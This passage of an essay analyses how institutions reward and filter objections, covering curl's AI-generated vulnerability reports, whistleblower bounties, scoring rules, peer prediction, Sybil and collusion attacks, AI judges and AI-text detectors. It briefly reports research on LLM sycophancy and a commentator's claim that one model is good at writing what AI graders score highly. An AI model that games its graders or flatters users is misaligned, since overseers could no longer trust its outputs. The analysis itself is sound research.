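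Accurate reports are harder to deal with than false ones, since the team can't responsibly discard them. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all of them involving AI. In one week of October, about ten arrived each day. On 26 October the project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help. One objection was that researchers might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) replies that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

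In November, an AI scanning service from Anthropic that curl had asked to join sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described. If senders had lost a deposit for each report that wasn't a vulnerability, they would have lost 40 deposits, including 36 for reports of real bugs.

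Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 5 December 2026 describes a project still under strain, with 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. The team had put off another 25 of the scanner's findings until after its next release.

Even a token reward can draw more reports than one person can check. For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has sent small cheques to readers who find errors in his books. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that he had temporarily stopped accepting error reports because readers could generate them with AI faster than he could check them.

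### Whistleblower awards in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and issued final orders denying awards to 275.

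The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, including claims with no plausible connection between the person's tip and the case. It barred five people in the 2025 fiscal year. The rule applies only to claims for money, which people file after a case succeeds, so it does not limit how many tips they can send. Of about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, puts the number from everyone else at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, and the SEC's figures put it at about 15,000 in 2025. Thousands of tips from two known people are at least easier to set aside than the same number from thousands of accounts.

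When the bounty is a share of the penalty, a whistleblower may earn more by waiting for a fraud to grow. In 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. It reduced four more because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

The best evidence on whether larger awards bring more worthless cases comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a firm for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers 5,138 such lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country, and the paper compares changes in the courts there with changes elsewhere.

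The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Department of Justice investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, the percentage of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the percentage settled rose by 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless suits, the percentages joined and settled should have fallen. If 28 of every 100 suits had settled before, for example, a 3% rise would bring the share to 28.8%. About 31 of 107 suits would then settle, nearly three more settlements from seven more suits.

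However, settlement is an imperfect measure of merit. One of the three decisions weakened the department's control over settlements, so it may have joined more cases to police them. Higher potential damages might also persuade a firm to settle a weak case. The study is good evidence against a flood of worthless suits, but weaker evidence that the extra suits were better than the old ones.

The contrast with curl probably comes from the greater burden on the person filing. A lawsuit takes years, and a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has good reason to turn down a hopeless case. The law also blocks suits that repeat an earlier one or rely on public information, so copying pays nothing. Even so, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits settled. AI may have made complaints easier to draft since 2012, but it hasn't removed these barriers.

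Spagnolo and Nyreröd's survey of wider research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, calls the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging". That evidence covers the information the programmes bring in, the wrongdoing they deter and their running costs.

### Britain's change of direction

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority came to the opposite conclusion in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), which reported on a visit to their American counterparts. The British regulators warned that rewards could attract opportunists with rumours, tempt people to draw others into a crime in order to report it, and make paid witnesses less credible in court. They also found no evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports.

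That last finding was reasonable at the time but is now out of date. The SEC scheme was only a few years old, and the American agencies had made at most a handful of awards. The False Claims Act study has since found that lawsuits increased without a fall in the share settled, though it concerns fraud against the government and may not apply to banking. Entrapment is still a concern. Reducing the awards of people who took part in the wrongdoing only partly addresses it, because the SEC has to find out what they did.

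British policy has moved towards paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority launched a reward scheme for reports of serious tax avoidance and evasion by the wealthiest people and largest businesses (Newsroom America, *IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme*, 2026). On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on rewards from the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). Under the plan, people could receive money for information that leads to a corporate conviction (Hodge, *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*, 2026). Lawyers quickly repeated the 2014 warning about moral hazard (Ward-Brennan, *'Moral hazard'*, 2026).

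### A prize for changing the organisation's mind

A contest for criticism of an organisation's beliefs about the distant future has to reward something other than confirmed errors, because such criticism can't be confirmed within days as a software flaw can. In 2023 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays on two questions that guided its spending. The first was how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, and the second was how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070.

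A panel of the organisation's staff judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking. An essay could do this by changing a judge's estimate or how certain the judge was, or by clarifying which disagreement mattered most. The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor essays to one person's known opinions.

This method gives no credit for how far an entry departs from the organisation's view, how politely it is worded or how many people agree with it. But it does reward persuasion, and a persuasive essay can move the judges away from the truth. The entries also criticised the judges' own views, so an entrant might reasonably have chosen a criticism the judges were nearly ready to accept over a more fundamental one. Anonymity hides the judges' individual opinions, but entrants can still read the opinions an organisation has published.

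### Deposits, reputation, bans and caps

Bans, caps and reputation all depend on knowing who sent a report, whereas a deposit applies to each report separately. The difference matters when one person can open many accounts. This table returns to the careless sender who gains $8 per report from the grant panel's bounty:

| Measure | Sender with one account | Sender with unlimited free accounts |
|---|---|---|
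| None | Gains $8 per report | Gains $8 per report |
| Deposit of $14 | Loses about $6 per report | Loses about $6 per report |
| Ban after three rejections | Gains about $24, then has to stop | Gains $8 per report |
| Cap of two open reports | Gains $16 at a time | Gains $8 per report |
| Reading proven senders first | Waits behind them | Waits behind them |

A ban therefore deters this sender only if a new account costs more than about $24. The SEC's bar is stronger than curl's bans were because it applies to a person, who must reveal their identity before receiving any money.

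Unlike a deposit, a cap protects the checker's time even when every report is accurate. In October 2026, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not the contributor used AI (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). But the same limit on reports would hold back an expert who had found ten real flaws.

A reputation earned through past work acts like a deposit, because the sender can lose it. But like a patient Community Notes rater, a sender can build up a good record with easy, accurate reports and then exploit it. Reputation also puts every newcomer at the back of the queue. If the panel doesn't have time to read every report, a first-time objector who has found a real flaw may wait as long as a careless sender.

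### Protection without payment

An institution can also make objecting safer without making it profitable. Suppose an employee knows of a fraud, and stopping it is worth $5,000 to her. She expects retaliation to cost her $20,000 and has a 60% chance of proving her case. She would need a prize of more than $25,000 for reporting to be worth the risk. But if an outsider can produce a report for $2, a prize that large makes it profitable to send any accusation with more than a 0.008% chance of success.

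If the law instead reduces her expected loss from retaliation to below $5,000, she will report the fraud without a prize. The outsider gains nothing, since the firm could not retaliate against him anyway. Protection can still attract some invented objections, for example from an employee who expects to lose her job and hopes a complaint will make her harder to dismiss. But there is much less to gain than from a prize, and only people inside the organisation can gain it.

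Protection also covers people whose reports don't lead to a penalty. The British regulators noted that fewer than 1% of the whistleblowing cases they received ended in a financial penalty, so rewards would have left out nearly all whistleblowers. Whistleblowers told the regulators they would rather have better protection for all than large payments for a few. The Financial Conduct Authority offered no rewards, yet the number of cases it recorded rose 55% in 2012 and another 42% in 2013. Those figures do not show how many of the reports were useful.

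Legal protection often fails. American law prohibited retaliation against people who sued under the False Claims Act, yet in more than a third of the lawsuits, employees said the firm had fired them, and they reported no retaliation in only 21%. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues up to ten years later, a loss of about $6,000 a year. The average expected reward of $140,000 more than covers this, but most suits never settled, so many people lost income and received no reward.

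Payment is also a poor substitute for protection. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *When and Why Do Whistleblower Reward Programs Succeed?* (2023), Kenya's reward programme has been ineffective partly because the country protects whistleblowers so poorly that few will risk reporting.

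## Scoring an objection by what it adds

A bounty pays only for confirmed flaws. But a reviewer can have good reason to think that a project will probably fail without finding an error that anyone could confirm. To reward her, the grant panel would have to score how much her objection improves its judgment, regardless of how far the objection is from the majority view, how it is worded or what backing it has. The best way to do that depends on whether the panel will ever learn the right answer.

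### Paying for a better forecast

If the outcome will become known, the panel can use a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. The panel publishes an estimate of the chance that a project will succeed, and anyone can replace the estimate with their own. When the project ends, each person who changed the estimate receives

payment = score of the new estimate − score of the estimate it replaced.

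The scores come from a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Suppose a project's estimated chance of success is 0.8 and a reviewer moves it to 0.5. If the project fails, the old estimate scores 0.36 and hers scores 0.75, so she gains 0.39. If it succeeds, the old estimate scores 0.96 and hers scores 0.75, so she loses 0.21.

Someone who thinks 0.8 was right expects to lose by making the same move:

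0.2 × 0.39 − 0.8 × 0.21 = −0.09.

In general, a person who believes the chance of success is p expects to gain

(p − old estimate)² − (p − new estimate)².

This is positive only if her belief is closer to the new estimate than to the old one. Moving the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore gives a positive expected score only to someone whose belief is below 0.65, the halfway point.

The next table rescores three objections that the panel earlier ranked with its formula D. The reviewer who found a real flaw now puts the chance of success at 0.5. The other two objectors know nothing about the project and accept the panel's 0.8.

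| Objector | Score under D | Change to the estimate | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who found a flaw | 41 | 0.8 to 0.5 | +0.09 |
| Author of the empty objection | 92.5 | 0.8 to 0.05 | −0.56 |
| Near-supporter with stock phrases and ten accounts | 50 | 0.8 to 0.75 | −0.0025 |

The reviewer moves from last place to first. Manufactured dissent lowers the objector's score more the further it strays from what they believe. Phrases that signal good faith earn nothing because wording isn't part of the formula.

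The reviewer earns nothing extra by using fake accounts (Sybils) either. If the project fails, a reviewer who uses three accounts to move the estimate from 0.8 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.5 gains 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11, again a total of 0.39. If it succeeds, the reviewer loses 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, a total of 0.21.

This protection disappears if the panel pays winners but doesn't collect from losers. An attacker could then use one account to move the estimate from 0.8 to 0 and another to move it from 0 to 1. The first gains 0.64 if the project fails, the second gains 1 if it succeeds, and the attacker abandons whichever account lost. More pairs of accounts would bring more winnings. The panel can prevent this by taking a deposit equal to the largest possible loss, which is 0.21 for the reviewer's move.

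Collecting losses from participants also limits what the panel pays. The payments add up to the final estimate's score minus the first estimate's score, so a panel that starts with an estimate of 0.8 never pays more than 0.64 in total, however many people take part.

Splitting a move can still raise a reviewer's expected score if other people change the estimate in between. Suppose the reviewer who believes 0.5 first raises the estimate from 0.8 to 0.9, and others take this as good news and raise it to 0.95. She then moves it to 0.5. She expects to lose 0.07 on the first move and gain about 0.20 on the second, for a net gain of about 0.13, compared with 0.09 from moving straight to 0.5. This is risky because if someone returns the estimate to 0.8 before her second move, her expected net gain is only 0.02.

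A rival applicant who stands to gain more than 0.09 from the project's rejection might also accept a loss and move the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 without believing it. Anyone who still believes 0.8 can then expect to earn 0.09 by moving it back, so the rival's loss pays for the correction. The correction works only if such a person notices the change before the panel decides.

Rejected projects are a bigger problem because they have no outcome. If the panel funds only projects above 0.6 and cancels payments on the rest, the rival can push the estimate to 0.5 and lose nothing. The panel could fund a random 5% of the projects it would otherwise reject and multiply the payments on those by 20. The expected payments would be the same as before, but the largest possible loss on the reviewer's move and her deposit would both rise from 0.21 to 4.2.

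### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Often the panel will never learn the right answer to a question, such as whether a neglected field deserves more money. Peer prediction pays for an answer by comparing it with other people's answers rather than with the truth. Hanson points out in *Surprising Popularity* that one such method, unlike a prediction market, doesn't require the organisers to learn the truth later, so they can use it on almost any topic.

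That method is the Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Everyone who gave a particular answer then receives an information score of

log(share who gave it / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of reviewers say that a proposal has a serious flaw and people predicted 20%. Those reviewers each score log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41 using natural logarithms. Those who say it has no serious flaw score log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A separate prediction score rewards accurate predictions, and everyone who predicted 20% loses about 0.03 on it.

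This differs from a minority reward, because an answer can be rare and still score badly. If people predicted that 10% would report a flaw and only 5% did, each person who reported it scores −0.69.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a flaw is either obscure, so that 10% of reviewers notice it, or fairly clear, so that 50% do, and that these possibilities are equally likely. A reviewer who notices it has some reason to think it is clear, and expects 43% of the group to notice it. One who sees no flaw expects 24%. In a large group where everyone else is honest, these are their expected information scores:

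| | Reports a flaw | Reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a flaw | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Noticed no flaw | −0.45 | +0.03 |

Both do best by being honest, so manufactured dissent loses money on average. Pretending to object in good faith gains nothing, because reviewers only choose an answer and give a number. The scores still reward people for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong, and they cannot correct an error that the whole group shares.

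An attacker can easily defeat this method with fake accounts, known as Sybils. Suppose 20 of 100 real reviewers report a flaw and everyone predicts 20%, so everybody scores zero. The attacker adds 25 accounts that also report a flaw and predict 20%. The share reporting a flaw rises to 36%, and each fake account earns 0.52 points after the penalty for its inaccurate prediction, or 13 points in total. Scores always add up to zero when the two parts of the score count equally, so these points come from the 80 real reviewers who saw no flaw, each of whom loses 0.29.

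### Resisting collusion

Real people can also agree on their answers in advance. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of customers rating a plumber. Under a simple form of peer prediction, a customer earns $1.54 for a good report that matches another customer's and $2.62 for a matching bad report. With the probabilities in their example, honest customers earn about $1.40 each on average. If they all agree to report bad work regardless of its quality, they earn $2.62 each.

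Their remedy is to compare each report with several others and to pay less for perfect agreement, since even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job. In one of their schemes for four reports, a report of good work earns 2.20 if two of the other three also report good work, but only 0.94 if all three do. Reporting honestly is then each customer's best choice, even if two of the four collude.

Jurca and Faltings calculated the cost of protecting against collusion in 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reports each. Protection added almost nothing to the cost when less than a third of the reporters colluded, but beyond that the cost rose exponentially. They also proved that when more than half collude, no payments can make honesty every colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do.

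These figures assume that colluders keep their own earnings. Someone who runs several accounts cares only about the total, so one account can lose money to help the others. Payments can make this person honest even if only one report comes from someone else, but they can be very expensive. The designer also has to know how many accounts might collude and how likely each kind of report is. The payments only offset what a liar could earn from the scheme itself, so they wouldn't deter a competing plumber who gains more from the false ratings than he loses in payments.

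Reviewers can also collude by swapping labels, saying "sound" to mean "flawed" and "flawed" to mean "sound". If every reviewer does this, the reports contain the same information as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that in a large class of schemes, honesty can never pay strictly more than every such swap. They design a scheme in which honesty pays at least as much as any swap and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule. A swap needs the whole group's cooperation, so it is probably a smaller danger to a panel than a few dozen Sybils.

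More recent designs deal with colluders who pay one another. *It Takes Two* (2024) adapts peer prediction to checking blockchain transactions. It allows for side payments but assumes that each colluder relies on her own observations. It describes several obstacles to also resisting colluders who pool what they know, as one person with several accounts automatically does. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) applies similar ideas to elections and proves that, in the limiting case of infinitely many voters, no coalition can gain by misreporting under its rule. One step in the proof is that a minority who want the same outcome whatever the facts can't change the result, which wouldn't help if Sybils turned that minority into a majority.

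### Experiments with truth serums

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that tested this scoring method on claims researchers could check. People said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful.

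*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes another experiment, by Gao and colleagues, that found the opposite effect. Participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, told the truth more often when they received a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. A panel whose reviewers already want to be honest could therefore get less honest reviews if it adds a payment that gives them a reason to coordinate.

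*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum to train a language model. The researchers gave the model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion, and sampled a group of responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted how the others would answer, and its truth serum score was the reward. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method needed no correct answers to learn from, but it used much more computing power than methods that did.

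It is less clear that the model improved because honest answers scored highest. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum also makes honesty an equilibrium but did not reduce sycophancy, whereas Peer Truth Serum, which rewards rarer answers more and requires no predictions, did. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the premium for rarity explains the improvement, although they compared only four methods on one set of questions. They also prove that information scores can't be raised by having every response follow the same agreed rule, but the proof doesn't cover coordination among only some of the responses.

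### The with-and-without test

Many objections have no outcome to bet on and don't reduce to a choice between fixed answers, so someone has to judge their substance. One way to do this is the with-and-without test, which compares the decision and its written justification with what they would have been without the objection.

Suppose the panel plans to fund a medical trial on the grounds that the trial is large enough to show whether the drug works. A reviewer notices that the sample-size calculation assumes no patient will drop out. Because of her objection, the panel funds the trial on condition that it recruits more people. She deserves credit even though the panel would have funded the trial anyway, because her objection kept the panel from relying on a false statement.

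An objection that is merely far from the majority view scores zero because it changes neither the decision nor its justification. To keep people from scoring higher by imitating good faith, an assistant can restate every objection in plain language before the judge sees it. The blunt and polite versions of the objection about the Norwegian trial would then read the same and get the same score.

If two accounts submit the same argument, removing either copy while the other remains changes nothing, so each appears worthless. An attacker could use a fake (Sybil) account to copy a sincere objection and wipe out its credit. The panel therefore has to group objections that make the same argument, remove the whole group at once, and credit whoever made the argument first.

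A misleading objection can also change a decision, so the judge has to decide whether the justification improved as well as whether it changed. Judging improvement is as hard as judging the objection directly, but the test narrows the question because the judge compares two specific justifications instead of rating how thoughtful an objection seems.

Comparing decisions made with and without an objection is difficult for people because a panel can't forget an objection it has read. The comparison would need two panels, which might disagree for other reasons. An AI model can consider the same file repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, but its answers also vary. Suppose a model approves a project half the time whether or not it sees the objection. In 20 runs with the objection and 20 without, the two approval rates could differ by 30 percentage points through chance alone. With 200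 runs of each kind, chance differences would rarely exceed 10 points.

### AI judges of substance

The value of such repeated runs depends on whether the model can recognise a better argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a closely related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

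Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, and almost every model was statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strength at other tasks does not guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

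Fable 5 scored higher (69%) on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That would be a serious weakness in a judge of objections, which usually has to compare several objections to the same proposal.

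*InsightPro* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas in 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, which correlated at 0.57 with one another. The exception was soundness, on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Soundness was also the quality the experts found hardest to agree on, and most objections are about it.

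The studies may differ partly because of their material. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, whose quality may have varied widely, whereas one model wrote all the proposals in TASTE.

The judge's accuracy matters a lot when there are many objections. Suppose one good objection arrives with ten empty ones, and the judge's scores follow a normal distribution. A judge that prefers the good objection to an empty one 60% of the time ranks it first among the eleven about 15% of the time, compared with 9% for a random order. A judge that prefers it 77% of the time ranks it first about a third of the time. Empty objections may be easier to recognise than weak research proposals, in which case a real judge would do better.

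An attacker would also tailor objections to the judge, whereas nobody tailored the proposals in TASTE that way. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one user's impression, but it suggests that the same model could be bad at judging objections and good at writing ones that please a judge.

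### Secret, rotating and combined metrics

A panel that can't measure contribution well may try to make its existing metric harder to game. Manheim lists four ways to do this: keeping the metric secret, choosing it at random, using several at once, and choosing it after people have acted.

Keeping a metric secret can reduce gaming only while it stays secret. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses how every reasonable voting rule sometimes encourages people to misstate their preferences to influence the result. People may do this less when they don't know the rule, but organisers often can't guarantee that they won't find out, just as hiding a computer system's design often can't guarantee its security. Staff may reveal a panel's metric, and outsiders can infer it from which objections succeed. Manheim adds that secrecy makes a metric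 seem less fair.

A rule can sometimes resist an attack even when it is public. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) simulated a public deliberation in which each person had one verified vote and a published rule selected the arguments. Members of a coalition tried to raise their own arguments by linking them to the most popular argument on their side. This tactic, the only one the result covers, had no measurable effect on how complete the selection was, whatever the coalition's size. The rule limited the bonus an argument could gain from a link, and that bonus did not pass along a chain of further links.

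Choosing a metric at random helps when faking is expensive. Suppose a high rank is worth $60 to an attacker, and the panel picks one of three metrics at random after all the objections have arrived. Faking a single metric succeeds a third of the time, so it is worth $20. This stops someone who would have to spend $30 to fake each metric. But someone whose AI tool can fake each metric for $2 will fake all three for $6.

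Random choice is more useful for deciding which objections to check thoroughly. Suppose the panel applies the with-and-without test to one objection in ten, and an objector who fails it loses both the $60 benefit and a deposit. An empty objection has a 90% chance of escaping the check, so the deposit would have to exceed $540 to make filing one unprofitable on average. If the panel checked half the objections, a deposit of just over $60 would be enough.

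Combining metrics can bring a score closer to the goal. Manheim gives the example of judging basketball players by height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone. But how the panel combines them matters. If the panel adds a contribution score of up to 50 points to its formula D, the reviewer who found the flaw rises from 41 to 91, which is still below the empty objection's 92.5.

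Multiplying D by the panel's rating of contribution, from 0 to 1, works better. The empty objection scores zero, much as it would under a quality gate, and the reviewer, with a contribution of 1, keeps her 41 points. But if someone uses stock phrases and extra accounts to raise an objection's D to 92.5, it scores 46 and ranks above hers even though it contributes half as much. To prevent that, the panel has to rank objections by contribution alone.

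## What the defences cost sincere dissenters

Any filter against manufactured dissent also stops some sincere dissent. Suppose the grant panel receives 1,000 objections, of which 50 are manufactured. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, so it flags

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 950 = 45 + 95 = 140.

Of the 140 flagged objections, 95 (68%) are sincere. Under a heavier attack, with half of the 1,000 objections manufactured, the same filter would flag 500, of which only 50 (10%) would be sincere. With just 50 manufactured objections, the filter would have to flag fewer than 4.7% of sincere objections for most of the flagged objections to be manufactured.

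The errors may also fall mainly on a small group. If the filter wrongly flags half of one group of 100 sincere objectors and 5.3% of the other 850, the total is still 95 people wrongly flagged.

### Detectors of AI writing

In 2023, researchers ran seven AI-text detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

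The best current detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested detectors on 9,687 English texts written by people. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Neither test examined non-native writers separately, but Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found no sign that another commercial detector, GPTZero, wrongly flagged international applicants to an American master's programme more often than others.

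A panel that uses a free detector may still do great harm. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Paying a human editor didn't reliably help. After editing, one detector's rate of wrong flags fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%.

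Even a detector that makes no mistakes can exclude a larger share of non-native writers, because more of them use AI. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 69.3% of international applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-generated, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. Human judgement is less reliable. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, half of them AI-generated, about a third of the essays the staff suspected of being AI-generated were human-written, according to GPTZero.

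A ban on AI text can also punish writers who use AI help honestly, while missing those who deliberately evade detection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the edited abstracts, depending on the detector and the abstracts' age. After a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI writing, had reworked the AI-written texts, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

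Suppose 300 of the panel's 950 sincere objectors ask a model to improve their wording, and all 50 manufactured objections go through a humanizer. Even at the lowest of those rates, the detector would flag 114 sincere objections and two manufactured ones.

Newer tools can distinguish help with wording from text generated entirely by AI. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector that flagged at least 90% of AI-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human-written reviews that a model had polished. Desai and colleagues asked models to identify separately who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas 99.3% of the time.

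These tools would spare many sincere objectors, but they still don't measure sincerity, because a sincere dissenter can have a model draft her whole objection and someone else can write a manufactured one by hand.

### Anonymity, documents and deposits

Proof of personhood keeps out Sybils, but an employee who fears retaliation may stay silent if she has to identify herself. The panel could have a separate office check her identity and pass on the objection without her name. This protects her less than it used to, because AI models can often recognise an author from a single text.

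Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. With no web access and no list of candidates, it named the right reviewer 55% of the time. People who have published a lot are most at risk of being identified. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

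The experts best placed to find a flaw may therefore be the easiest to unmask. They can partly protect themselves by rewriting their objections with AI, but not if the panel rejects AI-written text.

Checks on identity or residence also exclude sincere objectors. Leicester's planning rule requires objections from six different addresses, so objections from six residents of one hostel count as one. If 40 people object to the hostel's closure and half of them lack an accepted identity document, a document check cuts the count to 20 and may exclude the people with the most at stake.

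Deposits exclude people who can't spare the cash, however sure they are of being right. The $14 deposit in the panel's bounty scheme would stop few people, but the panel would need a deposit of more than $540 if it checked only one objection in ten. Spending more on checking therefore lets poorer people take part. The panel could also waive the deposit for people with little money, but it would have to limit each person to one waiver, which would again require an identity check.

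### Blunt people and newcomers

A metric that rewards good-faith markers disadvantages blunt people, even if they are open-minded. The blunt version of the objection about the Norwegian trial scored far lower than the polite one, although the argument was the same.

Unusual writing can also be mistaken for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. For only the first 300 words of longer posts, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic, so this is weak evidence about current detectors.

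Track-record scores disadvantage newcomers. Suppose the panel weights each objector by

(correct objections + 1) / (resolved objections + 2),

a common way to avoid relying on a short record. A newcomer starts at 0.5. Someone who is right 80% of the time needs ten resolved objections to reach 0.75. If she objects once a month and each question resolves in a month, that takes ten months. If she objects once a year to projects that take five years, it takes 14 years. People who want influence therefore have a reason to avoid slow questions.

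Correct warnings about rare events can damage a forecaster's record. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a flood barrier will fail at 10% a year, and the panel puts it at 1%. In a year without a failure, her forecast has a squared error of 0.01 and the panel's has 0.0001, so the panel gets the better Brier score. Even if 10% is exactly right, the barrier has a 59% chance of surviving five years, which would leave her with a worse record than the panel.

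### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

These costs would be easier to avoid if a rule could identify harmful dissent directly. The tobacco industry's campaign is a good test of any such rule, because its effects and much of its internal planning are now public.

In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising money for research. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how industry representatives met staff at leading magazines and argued that responsible journalists had to present both sides. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated, "Doubt is our product." The companies thus used two good norms, scepticism about weak evidence and balance between opposing views, to prolong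 the controversy.

Yet some of the doubt was useful. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry who probably believed what he said, suggested that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered with a calculation. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene explains the whole difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. Fisher's objection led to a stronger case against smoking, but repeating it decades later added nothing.

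The tobacco industry also funded sound science. The cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds helped fund Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. A rule against industry funding would have excluded his work too.

### Can a rule identify harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent slows the growth of knowledge, because scientists spend time answering the same bad objections and become afraid to state their conclusions firmly. They don't rely on the dissenter's motive, which is hard to establish. In the tobacco case, an American court did not rule that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public until 2006. Biddle and Leuschner instead say that dissent from a claim is harmful if it meets all four of these conditions:

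1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
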